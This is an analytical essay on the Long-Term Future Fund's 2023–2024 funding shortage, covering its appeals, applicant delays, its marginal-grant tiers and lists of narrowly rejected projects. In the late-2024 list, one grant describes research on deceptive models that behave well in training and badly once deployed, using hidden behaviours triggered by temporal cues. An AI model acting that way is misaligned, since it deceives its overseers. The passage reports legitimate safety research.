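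Chan did not say how many applications were in the batch or how the fund had chosen them. A third to a half is close to the LTFF's earlier acceptance rates. According to Bergal and colleagues, the fund accepted 37.4% of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 50% of those that passed an initial screening. In the following eleven months, these rates fell to 19.3% and 23.7%. So Chan seems to have been applying roughly the fund's earlier standard, and the fund later accepted a lower proportion, as the warning had predicted.

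Habryka said that the next $1.3 million would fund one of the best sets of grant opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Raising that amount would take about $430,000 in donations before the match. Many of the applicants had just finished the MATS research program and wanted to continue projects they had started there. Their applications were better than usual, and they needed funding soon. Habryka thought that giving immediately was substantially better than giving in December, when larger funders might have stepped in.

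But Habryka was "honestly unsure" about the value of more than about $2 million in funding, and had enough reservations about the LTFF that Habryka was not raising money for it publicly. If the $2 million included the match, as the $1.3 million did, Habryka was endorsing donations to cover less than half of the $4.1 million shortfall in the same appeal. In the September session, Habryka attributed this modest endorsement to the fund's very limited staff and slow responses. On this view, there were plenty of good projects, but the LTFF would have trouble processing them all.

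Parikh estimated that a marginal grant made now was worth about 40% more per dollar than one made a few months later. Readers found this hard to believe, and one asked why, if it was true, the fund did not give researchers half their money now and the rest when the big donors arrived. A manager answered that a twelve-month grant was already a precarious way to live, and that people on three-month grants would spend much of their time looking for jobs. The manager, who also doubted Parikh's exact numbers, was comparing $100,000 in hand with $140,000 that a donor might be thinking of giving but had not promised. That comparison is a good reason to prefer money now, but mostly because the later money might never come. It does not show that the projects themselves would lose 40% of their value by waiting.

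Habryka had seen a similar surplus of projects elsewhere that summer. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) announced a $5 million grant round open to requests of almost any size. The round received about 600 requests totalling around $150 million. Habryka identified $15 million to $20 million of grants that would have met Habryka's previous bar at the LTFF and at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the area. With more time, Habryka might have found another $5 million to $10 million. Habryka expected the round to pay out between $5 million and $10 million, and later put the total at about $10 million in a discussion on *Uncommon career advice*, a page of posts about jobs and funding.

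Even if every dollar had gone to a project on Habryka's list, $5 million to $10 million of the grants already identified would have gone unfunded. The real figure was probably higher, because Lightspeed used several evaluators who did not necessarily share Habryka's preferences. But the estimate rests on one person's fairly quick judgment, and some of the unfunded projects may have found money elsewhere. Zhang said Lightspeed shared applicants as well as evaluators with the LTFF, so adding Lightspeed's unfunded grants to the LTFF's shortfall would count some projects twice.

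### Applicants left waiting

Some applicants whose grants were on hold did not know it. After the payout report came out, a commenter who had just spoken to an applicant who had heard nothing asked whether the fund had told those affected. Another person had applied at the end of April and sent two emails over four months without a reply. Someone from the fund apologised for missing the emails and said an explanation would follow.

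The most serious complaint came from JJ Hepburn, who said that his project, AI Safety Support, had run out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on its application. The project offered newcomers to AI safety advice, free health coaching and administrative help. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, it received $200,000 from the Future Fund, $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds before it closed in July 2023.

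A few days after announcing the closure, Hepburn learned that the LTFF was itself short of money. Knowing this earlier would have helped, because Hepburn had recently been talking to someone who could have paid for AI Safety Support for a year. This person hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not reached a decision. They assumed that the fund had plenty of money and must have some private concern about the project. So the LTFF's silence may have lost the project this donor's money as well.

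Hepburn reasoned that the LTFF would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the normal bar. This is plausible, but the fund's delays had other causes. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023 but an all-time mean of 54 days, which suggests that a minority of applicants waited far longer than most. AI Safety Support may have been among them only because a busy manager had not got to its application.

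Hepburn was also burnt out and no longer wanted to run the project through another round of fundraising, even if the grant came. In a comment beneath the organisational update, Hepburn called the experience with EA Funds a significant part of the decision to close. AI Safety Support's case is therefore good evidence that the fund handled its shortage badly, but weaker evidence that the shortage kept the managers from funding a project they wanted to support, since they never published a judgment of it.

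In the September session, applicants pressed the managers about delays. Zhang put the median wait at about a month and the average at about two, and said that holding and referring applications was making the delays worse. Ryan Carey, a commenter, called the malfunction "severe". The website still promised an answer within eight weeks, but the fund sometimes missed this deadline. Weeks later, applicants might still have to send several emails to find out what was happening. Carey suggested that people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere.

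Zhang thought this was fair. Parikh disagreed, having heard similar complaints about every established funder in effective altruism. Abraham Rowe, who had long raised money for nonprofits, guessed that 80% of institutional funders take longer than two months. Hepburn cared more about uncertainty than speed, and later wrote on *Uncommon career advice* that a decision promised in 90 days and delivered in 85 is better for an applicant than one promised in 30 and delivered in 35.

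Hepburn proposed returning to fixed rounds. A fund would collect donations and applications over the same 90 days, rank the applications, and then announce how much money people had asked for and how much it had given out. Rejected applicants would know when money was the reason. A fund manager objected that some of the LTFF's most valuable grants needed very quick decisions. Fixed rounds would still have produced a regular public record of the shortage, which the LTFF's rolling system did not, but total requests would overstate the gap unless the fund also published how many it considered good enough to fund.

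### From September to the end of the match

On 13 September Zhang updated the appeal to say that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, counting only money in the bank and very credible promises, and that the match would bring this to $3.3 million. Zhang wrote that the fund was "no longer very funding constrained" for the next six months or so, although it could still make good grants with more money.

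With $3.3 million for six months, the fund could spend $550,000 a month, or 55% of its $1 million target, so Zhang's description somewhat understated the shortage. The emergency had passed in the sense that the fund could now pay for its highest-rated applications and about half of the next group, but many projects that had met the 2.5 bar still had no money. Zhang had left out less certain donations, including regular gifts expected later in the year, so $550,000 was a cautious estimate.

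Anyone appealing for donations has a reason to stress the need. Zhang also had a personal stake, and disclosed it. EA Funds had recently started paying for more than half of Zhang's working hours, and Zhang wrote that whether the budget could cover this was a key factor in deciding whether to stay. But the September update is some evidence of candour, because Zhang could have kept quiet about the worst being over while donors still had to give about $650,000 more to claim the whole match. EA Funds had also included in the appeal Habryka's doubts and a section on reasons not to donate.

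By 21 December, the LTFF had received enough donations to claim the full $3.5 million in matching funds from Open Philanthropy. Donors must have given at least $1.75 million, bringing the total to at least $5.25 million, or $875,000 a month over six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its match, and Zhang did not expect it to reach the limit before the offer ended in January. Zhang continued to ask for donations to the LTFF.

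Between May 2023 and March 2024 the fund paid out $5.36 million, a little under $490,000 a month. This was about half its monthly spending in the spring, so the cutback was real, but it was also well below what the money raised by December would have allowed. Much of the difference may be because payments lag behind decisions and the managers could not have known in September how much donors would give. Habryka's worry about staff may also explain some of it. Bergal was leaving by the end of October, the fund had not yet found a new chair, and one manager had warned that it would be hard to attract a good candidate without promising enough money to give away.

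## What more money would have bought: the August 2023 list

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* described 20 fictionalised grants. Parikh and Zhang sorted them into five tiers by how much the fund would need over the next six months to make them, from $100,000 to $10 million. Later that month, the two published an appeal under their forum names, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023). It pointed donors to the $5 million tier for examples of what an extra dollar would buy.

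### From scores to budgets

Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score, added up their costs from the top down, and grouped them by how large a budget the fund would need to reach them. Parikh and Zhang then drew applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and merged these into fictional ones.

Zhang illustrated the last step in October in *What do Marginal Grants at EAIF Look Like?* (Linch, 2023), which has a similar list for the EA Infrastructure Fund. If that fund had supported effective altruism groups in Oregon and Oklahoma, the list might show a grant to a group in British Columbia, which has a similar population and economy. Zhang might also change the dollar amount, so the costs in the August list may be partly fictional too.

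Suppose the fund receives four applications, which score 3.4, 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4 and would cost $40,000, $55,000, $90,000 and $15,000 respectively. The running totals are $40,000, $95,000, $185,000 and $200,000. With $95,000 the fund can support the first two, so its bar is 3.0. It would need $185,000, nearly twice as much, to lower the bar to 2.7.

More generally, let S(b) be the total cost of all applications that score at least b. A budget B then sets the bar at the score b where

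S(b) = B

A bigger budget means a lower bar. (Real applications add to the total in jumps, so the two sides only match approximately.) The Long-Term Future Fund published two points on this curve and a range for a third, all for six months of applications:

- S(2.5) is about $5 million.
- S(2.0) is about $7.5 million.
- S(2.9) is somewhere between $1 million and $5 million.

Projects that scored between 2.0 and 2.5 would have passed before November 2022 but not afterwards. Funding every project that scored at least 2.0 would cost $7.5 million every six months, and funding only those that scored at least 2.5 would cost $5 million, so the projects in between would cost about $2.5 million. At the fund's average grant of $34,600, that would pay for about 72 projects, or 12 a month.

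We can also make a rough guess at S(2.9). Bergal and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the grants above the bar were on hold. If those were the grants between 2.5 and 2.9, and they cost about as much on average as the others, S(2.9) was about 60% of $5 million, or $3 million. That is close to the $3.3 million the fund had raised by mid-September, including the match.

On these figures, about $2 million of projects scoring between 2.5 and 2.9 still had no funding. Together with the $2.5 million of projects scoring between 2.0 and 2.5, that makes roughly $4.5 million every six months in projects that met the early 2022 standard but fell below the August 2023 bar. The $2 million is much more of a guess than the $2.5 million.

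The formula works best for mid-sized budgets. Parikh and Zhang called the $100,000 case unrealistic, because many managers would probably quit and the rest would concentrate on referring applicants to other funders. Some managers and advisers would also oppose any biosecurity grant at that level, although one of that tier's three examples is a biosecurity grant. With $10 million, the fund might look for better projects of its own or save some of the money instead of lowering the bar so far.

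### The five tiers

Each tier contains only projects that the previous budget would not cover. If the fund raised $1.2 million, for example, it would probably pay for everything in the first two tiers and about $200,000 worth of the third.

| Six-month budget | Bar | Two of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science to look for new ways that advanced AI models fail ($55,000); a four-month fellowship for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000) |
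| $1M | Above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models ($120,000); four months' stipend for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a gifted master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000); two weeks' work on a paper about antitrust law and cooperation on AI safety ($2,500) |
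| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year's grant for a computer science PhD graduate to move into agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research ($85,000); a project management workshop for staff at longtermist organisations ($10,000) |
| $10M | Below 2.0 | A master's degree in conflict and security with a focus on AI and geopolitics ($75,000); travel for a PhD student to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference ($2,000) |

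The tiers differ most clearly in what applicants have already done. The $100,000 and $7.5 million tiers each include a computer science PhD graduate who wants a year's support. The graduate in the $100,000 tier is highly recommended and lives somewhere cheap. The one in the $7.5 million tier has already had a grant to learn about machine learning safety, did not produce substantial results, and now wants to change direction.

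Mentorship is a weaker guide to an applicant's tier. The master's graduate in the $5 million tier has a senior collaborator, and two of the three people in the top tier would be working with established organisations. But the $10 million tier includes a junior software engineer seeking $40,000 to continue alignment research at a notable research institution, so a good host evidently didn't make up for whatever else the managers thought was missing.

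Fewer of the projects further down the list are research. Nine of the 12 examples in the first three tiers pay one person to work or retrain for a while, compared with two of the eight in the last two tiers. The other six include two degree courses and a $58,000 plan to hire a communications firm to train professionals at longtermist organisations. But the $1 million tier includes $32,000 for a former research manager with repetitive strain injury to take four months off, get physical therapy and explore independent research, and the $7.5 million tier includes $11,000 for human evaluations in studies of how to fine-tune language models, which is fairly direct research.

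The managers' interest in the work also drops. They don't think the research in the conference paper is particularly impactful, but they might pay $2,000 for the trip if they had enough money.

Cost and academic credentials don't change much from tier to tier. The examples average $33,000 in the first tier, $52,000 in the second, $27,000 in the third (leaving out a cybersecurity graduate who would earn $50 an hour), $41,000 in the fourth and $32,000 in the fifth. Every tier includes somebody who has a PhD or is studying for one. When a reader asked whether several people just below the bar would do better applying together, someone from the fund thought it unlikely unless the group offered something specific, such as better mentors. If anything, the fund had tended to favour individuals in the past.

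About 12 of the 20 projects are clearly about AI safety, and two others concern biosecurity. The workshop and the communications training in the $7.5 million tier are for longtermist organisations in general. So the $2.5 million between 2.0 and 2.5 is an upper limit on the AI safety work there, and the real figure may be much lower.

### The borderline applicant

In the list, Zhang describes the borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate who shows some promise but is not exceptional. Some of these applicants have no mentor's project to pursue and instead want to take an introductory AI safety course, or to read and think until they have a detailed view of which catastrophic risks are most pressing. They then hope to change careers.

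Zhang put this description in the $5 million tier, but estimated that the median application of this kind would score between 2.0 and 2.5. It therefore belongs in the $7.5 million tier, with the projects that would have been funded only under the old bar. A donor who thought it was typical of the $5 million tier would have underestimated the projects the fund was asking them to pay for.

In the September question-and-answer session that Linch had announced, a manager quoted this description and said such applicants were now well below the bar. The manager thought that, over a longer period, the marginal grant across the longtermist community would be only a bit better than a grant to one of them. For many recipients of such grants, the main expected benefit was the chance that they would prove surprisingly good at alignment research.

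The manager also estimated the value of a marginal researcher, meaning one who is only just worth funding and whose work is therefore worth roughly what it costs. Supporting a researcher costs about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that indefinitely is equivalent to spending $1 million in 2023 ($100,000 ÷ 0.10), or about $1.6 million in 2028. The manager guessed that a decent number of people were worth ten times as much, and that a few might be worth a hundred times as much.

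With these numbers, a first grant can look worthwhile even if it is very unlikely to succeed. Suppose a $50,000 stipend might reveal someone whose work is worth $10 million and who costs $1 million to support. The gain would be $9 million, so the stipend pays for itself if the chance of finding such a person is at least 1 in 180. This calculation leaves out what else the $50,000 could do and whether the person would have entered the field anyway. It would also be hard for a manager to tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 300 chance by reading an application. A mentor and a fund manager could easily disagree about that even if both were careful.

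### Rough scores and a small sample

The ranking is probably most accurate around 2.5, because managers scored carefully only near the bar, which stood at 2.5 for nearly all of the six months that Parikh used. The $5 million total depends only on whether they put applications on the correct side of 2.5, which they were doing anyway. But the $7.5 million total depends on a division at 2.0, and a manager who had already decided to reject an application had little reason to consider whether it deserved 1.8 or 2.2. The $2.5 million is the difference between the two totals, so any error in the $7.5 million total carries over to it.

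The division between the first two tiers may be rougher still, because both contain applications that scored comfortably above the bar.

The scores were also not estimates of cost-effectiveness. Managers considered cost, as they explained in comments on the forum copy of the payout report by Bergal and colleagues. One guessed that managers made explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. Another usually compared an application with an imaginary grant that was only just worth making. If the application cost twice as much as that grant, the manager would consider whether two of the imaginary grants would do more good. This is a sensible way to decide whether an application is above the funding bar, but it doesn't show how far above or below the bar the application should be, or whether an application that scored 3.5 and costs $120,000 should come before one that scored 3.0 and costs $7,500.

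The list gave readers even less information than the managers had. Parikh and Zhang acknowledged that an applicant's quality and fit with their project strongly affected the fund's decisions, but the list contains little information about either. They advised people not to tailor applications to resemble the top tiers, because they did not expect this to help. The list also omits private concerns like those Zhang described in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), so a one-line description of an application that narrowly missed funding can look much better than the real application did.

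A commenter pointed out a different problem with the random draw, which was that donors should care about the good done per dollar, but Parikh and Zhang had apparently given every application in a group the same chance of selection, whatever its cost. About 5% of the fund's grants were for roughly $2,000 or less, and another 5% were for roughly $169,000 or more. If a group contained one application for $2,000 and one for $169,000, an equal draw would pick the small one half the time, although the large one would account for almost 99% of the money. The commenter suggested making the chance of selection proportional to cost, and someone replied that this made sense.

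The 19 examples with a fixed published price average about $37,300, slightly more than the fund's average grant. But readers may get the wrong impression if they give each line equal weight. Seven of the 19 cost $50,000 or more and account for 73% of the total. The two weeks of work on antitrust law get as much space as the nine months for the master's graduate, which would cost 30 times as much.

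The small number of examples is a bigger worry. The three in the first tier add up to $99,000, almost the whole budget. The next four cost $209,500, out of the $900,000 that separates the first tier from the second. In the $5 million tier, which Zhang and Parikh recommended to donors, the four examples with fixed prices cost $107,500 out of another $4 million. That is less than 3%, the smallest share of any tier. At $7.5 million, the examples cover less than 7% of the additional money. With so few examples, one unusual application could change how a tier looks, and the differences between neighbouring tiers may partly be luck.

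The fund had also never spent $7.5 million in six months under the old bar. Parikh and Zhang put its past spending at roughly $5 million to $6 million per six months, so with $5 million and a bar of 2.5 it would have spent about as much as before, or slightly less, on stronger applications. The $2.5 million difference is the extra money the fund would have needed to apply its old bar to the people who were now applying, not the amount by which its spending had fallen.

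The list was part of a fundraising campaign, and near the end Parikh and Zhang asked readers to donate if they thought the grants above the $1 million tier were valuable. It seems to have persuaded some of them. One reader had been thinking of moving donations elsewhere because the fund's processes were so obscure, but now expected to keep giving. Another became much more likely to recommend the fund. A third, who worked on software for effective altruism, now thought their own work was probably less important than these projects and that they might do better to earn money and donate it.

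Still, random selection limited how far Parikh and Zhang could pick flattering cases. The list included a grantee with nothing substantial to show for an earlier grant, and research that the managers themselves thought unimportant. A fundraiser choosing freely would probably have left out both. But Zhang decided how to merge and word the applications, and donors could not check the result because the originals were confidential.

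### When to give elsewhere

If donors had a good enough alternative, Parikh and Zhang advised them to give to it instead or save the money for later. A short formula shows how good the alternative had to be under the 2:1 match.

Suppose a dollar spent on the LTFF's marginal grants is worth 1, and a dollar spent on Open Philanthropy's other grants is worth p. A $1 donation brings the LTFF $3 but takes $2 away from those other grants, so its net value is 3 − 2p. For example, if the other grants are half as good as the LTFF's, the donation is worth 2, and the donor should give elsewhere only if a dollar there would be worth more than 2.

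The range of one to three covers values of p from 1 down to 0. It leaves out donors who preferred Open Philanthropy's judgment to the LTFF's. If they thought Open Philanthropy's other grants were 1.5 times as good as the LTFF's, a matched donation would achieve nothing on balance, because the match would cancel the benefit of their own dollar. Once the LTFF had claimed the whole match, an alternative only had to be better than the LTFF's marginal grants for donors to prefer it.

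Timing mattered too, because early money would go to the applications with the highest scores. In a comment beneath the appeal by Linch and calebp, Zhang imagined that the fund had waited until November to ask for help and had operated on about $100,000 a month in donations until then. In that case, Zhang would probably have preferred an extra $10,000 immediately to an extra $20,000 in December, when year-end donations would have lowered the bar for funding. But the appeal would bring in money sooner and shrink this advantage, and Zhang admitted to being confused about how large it would be.

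All of this advice depends on donors being able to judge how good a marginal grant is. When Linch published the Infrastructure Fund's list in October, one reader asked for the examples' expected value, and another agreed that this would help if the list was meant to persuade donors. Neither list includes these estimates, so donors had to judge from one-line descriptions of fictional grants.

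## Projects that narrowly missed: the lists of November 2023 and late 2024

By mid-November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had a better idea of how much it could spend each month, so it could describe the effect of an extra donation more precisely than in August. On 15 November it published *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected*, in which Parikh and Zhang described ten fictionalised projects that had come very close to the bar but were rejected because the fund did not have enough money. Each blends one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months.

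Together the ten projects would have cost $467,000. Donors had so far given $1.28 million of the $1.75 million needed to claim all of Open Philanthropy's match, so Open Philanthropy would still add two dollars for each new dollar donated. At that rate, about $156,000 in new donations would have been enough to fund the whole list.

### Ten refusals

Five of the ten projects are technical research on AI, and they account for two-thirds of the money. Three are about AI governance, one would help a software engineer move into AI safety, and one is unrelated to AI. The costs range from $7,000 to $130,000, with a median of $35,000.

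The two most expensive projects both involve singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning systems in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are systems of this kind. For a toy example, take a model with two parameters, a and b, that multiplies its input by a × b. If the right output is always zero, the model is correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the correct settings form two crossing lines and not a single point. The theory scores a family of similar solutions, after training on n examples, at approximately

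nL + λ log n

where L is the average error and a lower score is better. The number λ measures complexity, and it is smaller when more of the nearby settings work almost equally well. In ordinary statistics λ is half the number of parameters, which would be 1 for the toy model, but the crossing lines bring it down to ½. A simple solution can therefore beat a slightly more accurate one when there is little data, and lose to it later. Some AI safety researchers hope to use such switches to find the moments in training when a network forms new internal structure, an approach called developmental interpretability.

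One applicant asked for $100,000 over 16 months to finish a PhD independently, after moving away from its original topic. They planned to help extend the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and expected to publish two papers on developmental interpretability. They also planned to study what happens when the people training an AI system see only part of what it does. For example, someone giving feedback through a camera may not be able to tell whether a robot has cleaned the kitchen or pushed the mess out of view. The applicant had a notable background in theoretical research and had supervised relevant projects.

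The other applicant asked for $130,000 for a year of independent research combining singular learning theory with the study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learning system to one solution when several fit the data. The research would also cover collective identity, value theory, interpretability and corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it). The applicant had written several well-received posts on alignment. But the plan included a lot of topics for one year, and the same money could fund nearly four grants of the fund's average size, so a manager could have liked the applicant and still preferred to make four other grants.

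The lie-detector project is easier to judge. The applicant asked for $50,000 to spend nine months studying what large language models can be said to know and building tools to detect when they lie. They had two workshop papers, one of which had placed in the top three of a competition at a leading machine learning conference. An earlier, smaller grant from the fund had been "fairly successful", though not in the top 5% of the previous year's results. The fund made about 250 grants in 2022, so the top 5% would be roughly a dozen, and an applicant could miss it while doing better than most grantees.

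A third kind of project was a $30,000 report to persuade investors in technology firms and chipmakers to press those companies for better safety practices. The applicant had a philosophy degree from Cambridge and three years' experience in responsible investment research, and planned to spread the report through their own contacts in finance. The money would cover four months' salary, design, equipment and promotion. The report's value depends heavily on whether investors would act on it, which is hard to predict from an application. OpenAI and Anthropic were also privately held in 2023, so ordinary shareholders could press the two companies' suppliers and corporate backers but not the companies themselves.

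Two other applicants wanted to work on policy in Washington. One, with less than three years of professional experience, asked for $40,000 to spend six months meeting more than 50 people in AI governance and applying for jobs. The other, a British fellow at a think tank, already had informal job offers from the US government but needed about $10,000 for an immigration lawyer and fees to get a green card, which most national security jobs there require. This second grant could have been very cost-effective, unless the applicant would have found the money anyway.

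The software engineer wanted $50,000 for six months of courses, interview preparation and experiments on the inner workings of a game-playing AI system. Another applicant wanted $25,000 to keep working on a language model that plays chess, including making it play less aggressively. This applicant had already spent a year on the work under a previous LTFF grant, producing a training dataset and some initial analysis. The cheapest project, at $7,000, would have let a recent Cambridge master's graduate spend four months on a paper about how AI systems can learn social norms.

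The one project outside AI was a four-month, $25,000 study of how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. The list includes praise for the applicant's publications and contacts, and the only reason it gives for the refusal is money. But in a forum comment shortly before, Zhang had said that the vote on this project was very close and that the managers' disagreement about how to rank causes was large enough to affect the decision. In the September question-and-answer session by Zhang and colleagues, a manager mentioned a recent decision to direct nearly all of the fund's limited money to alignment, and said that nobody had objected.

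Zhang's comment also described two projects that were not on the list. The managers narrowly rejected a $5,000 request from a mathematical physics graduate, partly because they doubted that the research problem was tractable. They also narrowly voted down a $50,000 project on theories of agency, despite a very strong recommendation from an expert they respected. So the managers could have doubts about a project they refused for lack of money, even though they would have funded it with a larger budget.

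### Nine borderline cases

The second list, *The Grant Decision Boundary: Recent Cases from the Long-Term Future Fund*, came out on 29 November 2024. It describes nine projects from the previous six months, costing between $6,000 and $175,000, with a median of $50,000.

The fund "narrowly rejected or accepted" these nine projects, according to the introduction, which doesn't identify which were which. In the closing note, they are all "at or just below" the current bar. A reader asked for the individual decisions and pointed out that even "at" the bar was ambiguous, but got no answer. The list therefore gives examples of borderline projects in 2024 but can't be used to count those that went unfunded.

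Its most expensive entry, at $175,000, is three years of PhD work on measuring how predictable AI systems' behaviour is, so that people can deploy them more safely. That is about five times the fund's average grant. The applicant had published in major journals and tested large language models for safety.

Another applicant asked for $60,000 to spend six months studying deception and a model's sense of time. A deceptive model might behave well during training and badly once in use, but it would need a way to tell the two apart, such as a reference to events after its training data ends. The researcher would train models to have hidden behaviours triggered by cues of this kind, then test whether safety techniques removed them. The researcher had published in machine learning venues and expanded a technical volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150.

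The cheapest project would pay $6,000 to someone with a full-time industry job to work on interpretability at weekends. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break down a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. The applicant would try to replace some of these parts with short, readable Python programs and measure how much worse the model became at predicting text. If the model hardly got worse, the programs would describe well what those parts did.

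Two entries concern biosecurity. The larger is a proposed ten-month, $105,000 project to develop security standards for new machines that make DNA and policies for checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The applicant had already advised manufacturers and government agencies, some of which had adopted the recommendations. The other would give a doctoral student $40,000 towards a year of research on the security of advanced biotechnologies, with the rest coming from other funding sources.

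The remaining four are more varied. An expert in international law wanted $25,000 to finish a book on governing catastrophic AI risks, after other funders had paid for the earlier sections. A researcher with mentors in AI policy asked for $40,000 to study how companies and institutions form alliances over AI regulation. Three people would share $65,000 for three months' work on a test of how strongly language models pursue goals. And an organisation in Southeast Asia wanted $50,000 to expand an AI safety community that had grown from 20 members to more than 250. (The fund said to assume that all the proper nouns were fictional, so the real organisation may be somewhere else.)

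These descriptions all present the applicant's strengths and never mention a weakness, so a donor reading the 2024 list could easily wonder why anyone had hesitated to fund the projects. The November 2023 list is more useful here because it at least mentions some modest results and limited experience.

### Comparing the lists

| Kind of work | November 2023 (all refused) | Late 2024 (refused or accepted) |
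|---|---|---|
| Technical AI research | 5 projects, $312,000 | 4 projects, $306,000 |
| AI governance | 3 projects, $80,000 | 2 projects, $65,000 |
| Career change into technical AI safety | 1 project, $50,000 | None |
| AI safety community | None | 1 project, $50,000 |
| Outside AI | 1 project, $25,000 | 2 projects, $145,000 |
| Total | 10 projects, $467,000 | 9 projects, $566,000 |

Most of the money on both lists would go to individuals for living costs while they worked. Each of the ten 2023 projects would support one person, as would seven of the nine from 2024. Several would continue work already under way, including the chess model and the unfinished PhD on the first list, and the law book and the Southeast Asian community on the second. These applicants had shown they could make some progress, and refusing them could waste part of what they had done.

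The higher median cost in 2024 seems to come from longer projects, since monthly costs are similar in the two lists. The median is about $6,500 a month for the eight 2023 projects with a stated duration and about $6,250 a month for the seven full-time stipends in 2024, counting each of the three people on the shared project separately. In both lists, the two largest requests make up about half the total cost, so one or two big applications could greatly affect any estimate of the funding shortfall.

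We can't tell from the lists what share of all refused applications were about AI, or what share came from individuals. Parikh and Zhang chose the November examples for their quality, and Parikh warned that they were "a few of the most promising grants" the fund had recently turned down and were unlike its average refusal. The fund was refusing about 47 applications a month after more than a first look, based on totals that Zhang and colleagues gave for May 2023 to March 2024. At that rate, it would refuse about 140 in three months. The ten examples draw on between 10 and 30 applications, or about 7% to 21% of that number.

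Even a random sample this small would give only a very rough estimate of the share of projects outside AI. If one project in a random sample of ten were outside AI, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. For two in nine, the range is about 3% to 60%. The apparent growth in biosecurity between the lists could easily be chance, or the fund may have wanted to show donors a wider variety of work.

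A reader of the November list suggested a competition to build a statistical model predicting which applications would succeed. Someone from the fund called this "massively overkill" because the fund had accepted fewer than a thousand applications in its history, and worried that applicants would learn to game the results. The competition's data would still have let outsiders study the refusals properly.

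### What "fundable" means

A refused project was fundable in a limited sense if it would have cleared the bar earlier or if a manager wanted to fund it. The November 2023 projects probably meet the first condition. In June 2024, Zhang told donors that the bar had fallen to around its early 2023 level and that they should now read the November list as grants the fund would narrowly accept. The early 2023 bar was 2.5, so the November projects had presumably scored at least that. But Zhang based this advice on the change in the bar and did not say that anyone had rescored the projects.

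Four of the ten November projects involved interpretability, and by the time of Zhang's advice the fund had become moderately stricter about one branch of that field, mechanistic interpretability. The managers thought other funders and employers were now supporting more of this work, and they wanted to encourage people to try other approaches. A mechanistic interpretability project that narrowly missed in November could therefore have missed again in June, despite the lower general bar.

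The refusals on the late 2024 list are harder to place. Zhang had expected the bar to stay fairly stable in the months after June. If it was still about 2.5 that autumn, a project that narrowly missed it would have passed easily for most of 2022, when the bar was 2.0.

The second condition, that a manager wanted to pay for the project, depends on whose opinion counts. Parikh wrote in a footnote to the November list that "we" meant only Parikh and Zhang, and that others at the fund might disagree with their description of the fund's marginal rejections.

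Projects just above and just below the funding bar were much alike. When a reader suggested that a list of narrowly accepted grants would be less discouraging to applicants, someone from the fund answered that those grants would look "pretty similar to these". Quality had dropped sharply around the bar in the past, but this person did not think it did now. So it made little difference which of two borderline projects received the money. Funding both would have done nearly twice as much good as funding one, if the managers' judgments were right.

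Some near misses might have been funded if they had asked for less money. If the fund can get the same work for 20% less, each dollar achieves 25% more, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. When asked, the fund said that it made lower counter-offers "fairly regularly", but that applicants' other options often made a 20% cut unattractive. The software engineer, for example, had asked for only half of a previous salary, and a 20% cut would have reduced that to 40%. The fund did not say whether it had made counter-offers to the applicants behind the ten examples. If it had, some of them may have turned down a smaller grant, and the shortage would then have been partly a disagreement about pay.

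A fundable project was also not necessarily valuable, and its value can be hard to judge even after the fund has paid for the work. The fund had given Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith and a team that included another LTFF grantee used sparse autoencoders to find understandable patterns inside language models. Zhang thought research on this technique, by independent researchers and by Anthropic, was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. But a senior figure in the field who had read a draft of the payout report strongly objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable and that the independent results alone had not been convincing enough for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and lacked the technical knowledge to settle it.

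In that case the experts could read the papers. A refused project may have none, so the managers' forecast is usually all there is to judge it by. The managers were not very confident in their forecasts. Several had told readers of the forum LessWrong that they could not give strong assurances that the fund's work would avoid doing net harm.

A place on the list also doesn't mean that the project was the best use of a donation. Parikh admitted having little idea which projects larger organisations were narrowly turning down for lack of money, and was seriously considering spending part of the next four months finding out. If those projects turned out to be better, the fund might switch to supporting them, which would also take much less evaluation per dollar.

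### Private reasons for refusal

The main reason to doubt that good projects were going unfunded is adverse selection, which Zhang warned new donors about in a 2023 post. The projects still looking for money may include a disproportionate number that other funders have already examined and rejected. Such a project can look excellent to someone who does not know what the earlier funder found.

Zhang gave anonymised examples. One academic had presented a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was common there. Another applicant sounded smart, but had produced nothing from an earlier grant and had not explained why. In other cases Zhang had investigated rumours and found serious problems, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Perhaps the most common case on Zhang's list was that the fund had paid for an applicant's earlier research and found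 the results mediocre.

Some donors had made the problem worse by trying to predict the fund's decisions. They told a manager that they had supported projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, only more slowly. When the manager checked, the fund had already rejected several of these projects, and the manager doubted that it would approve some of the others.

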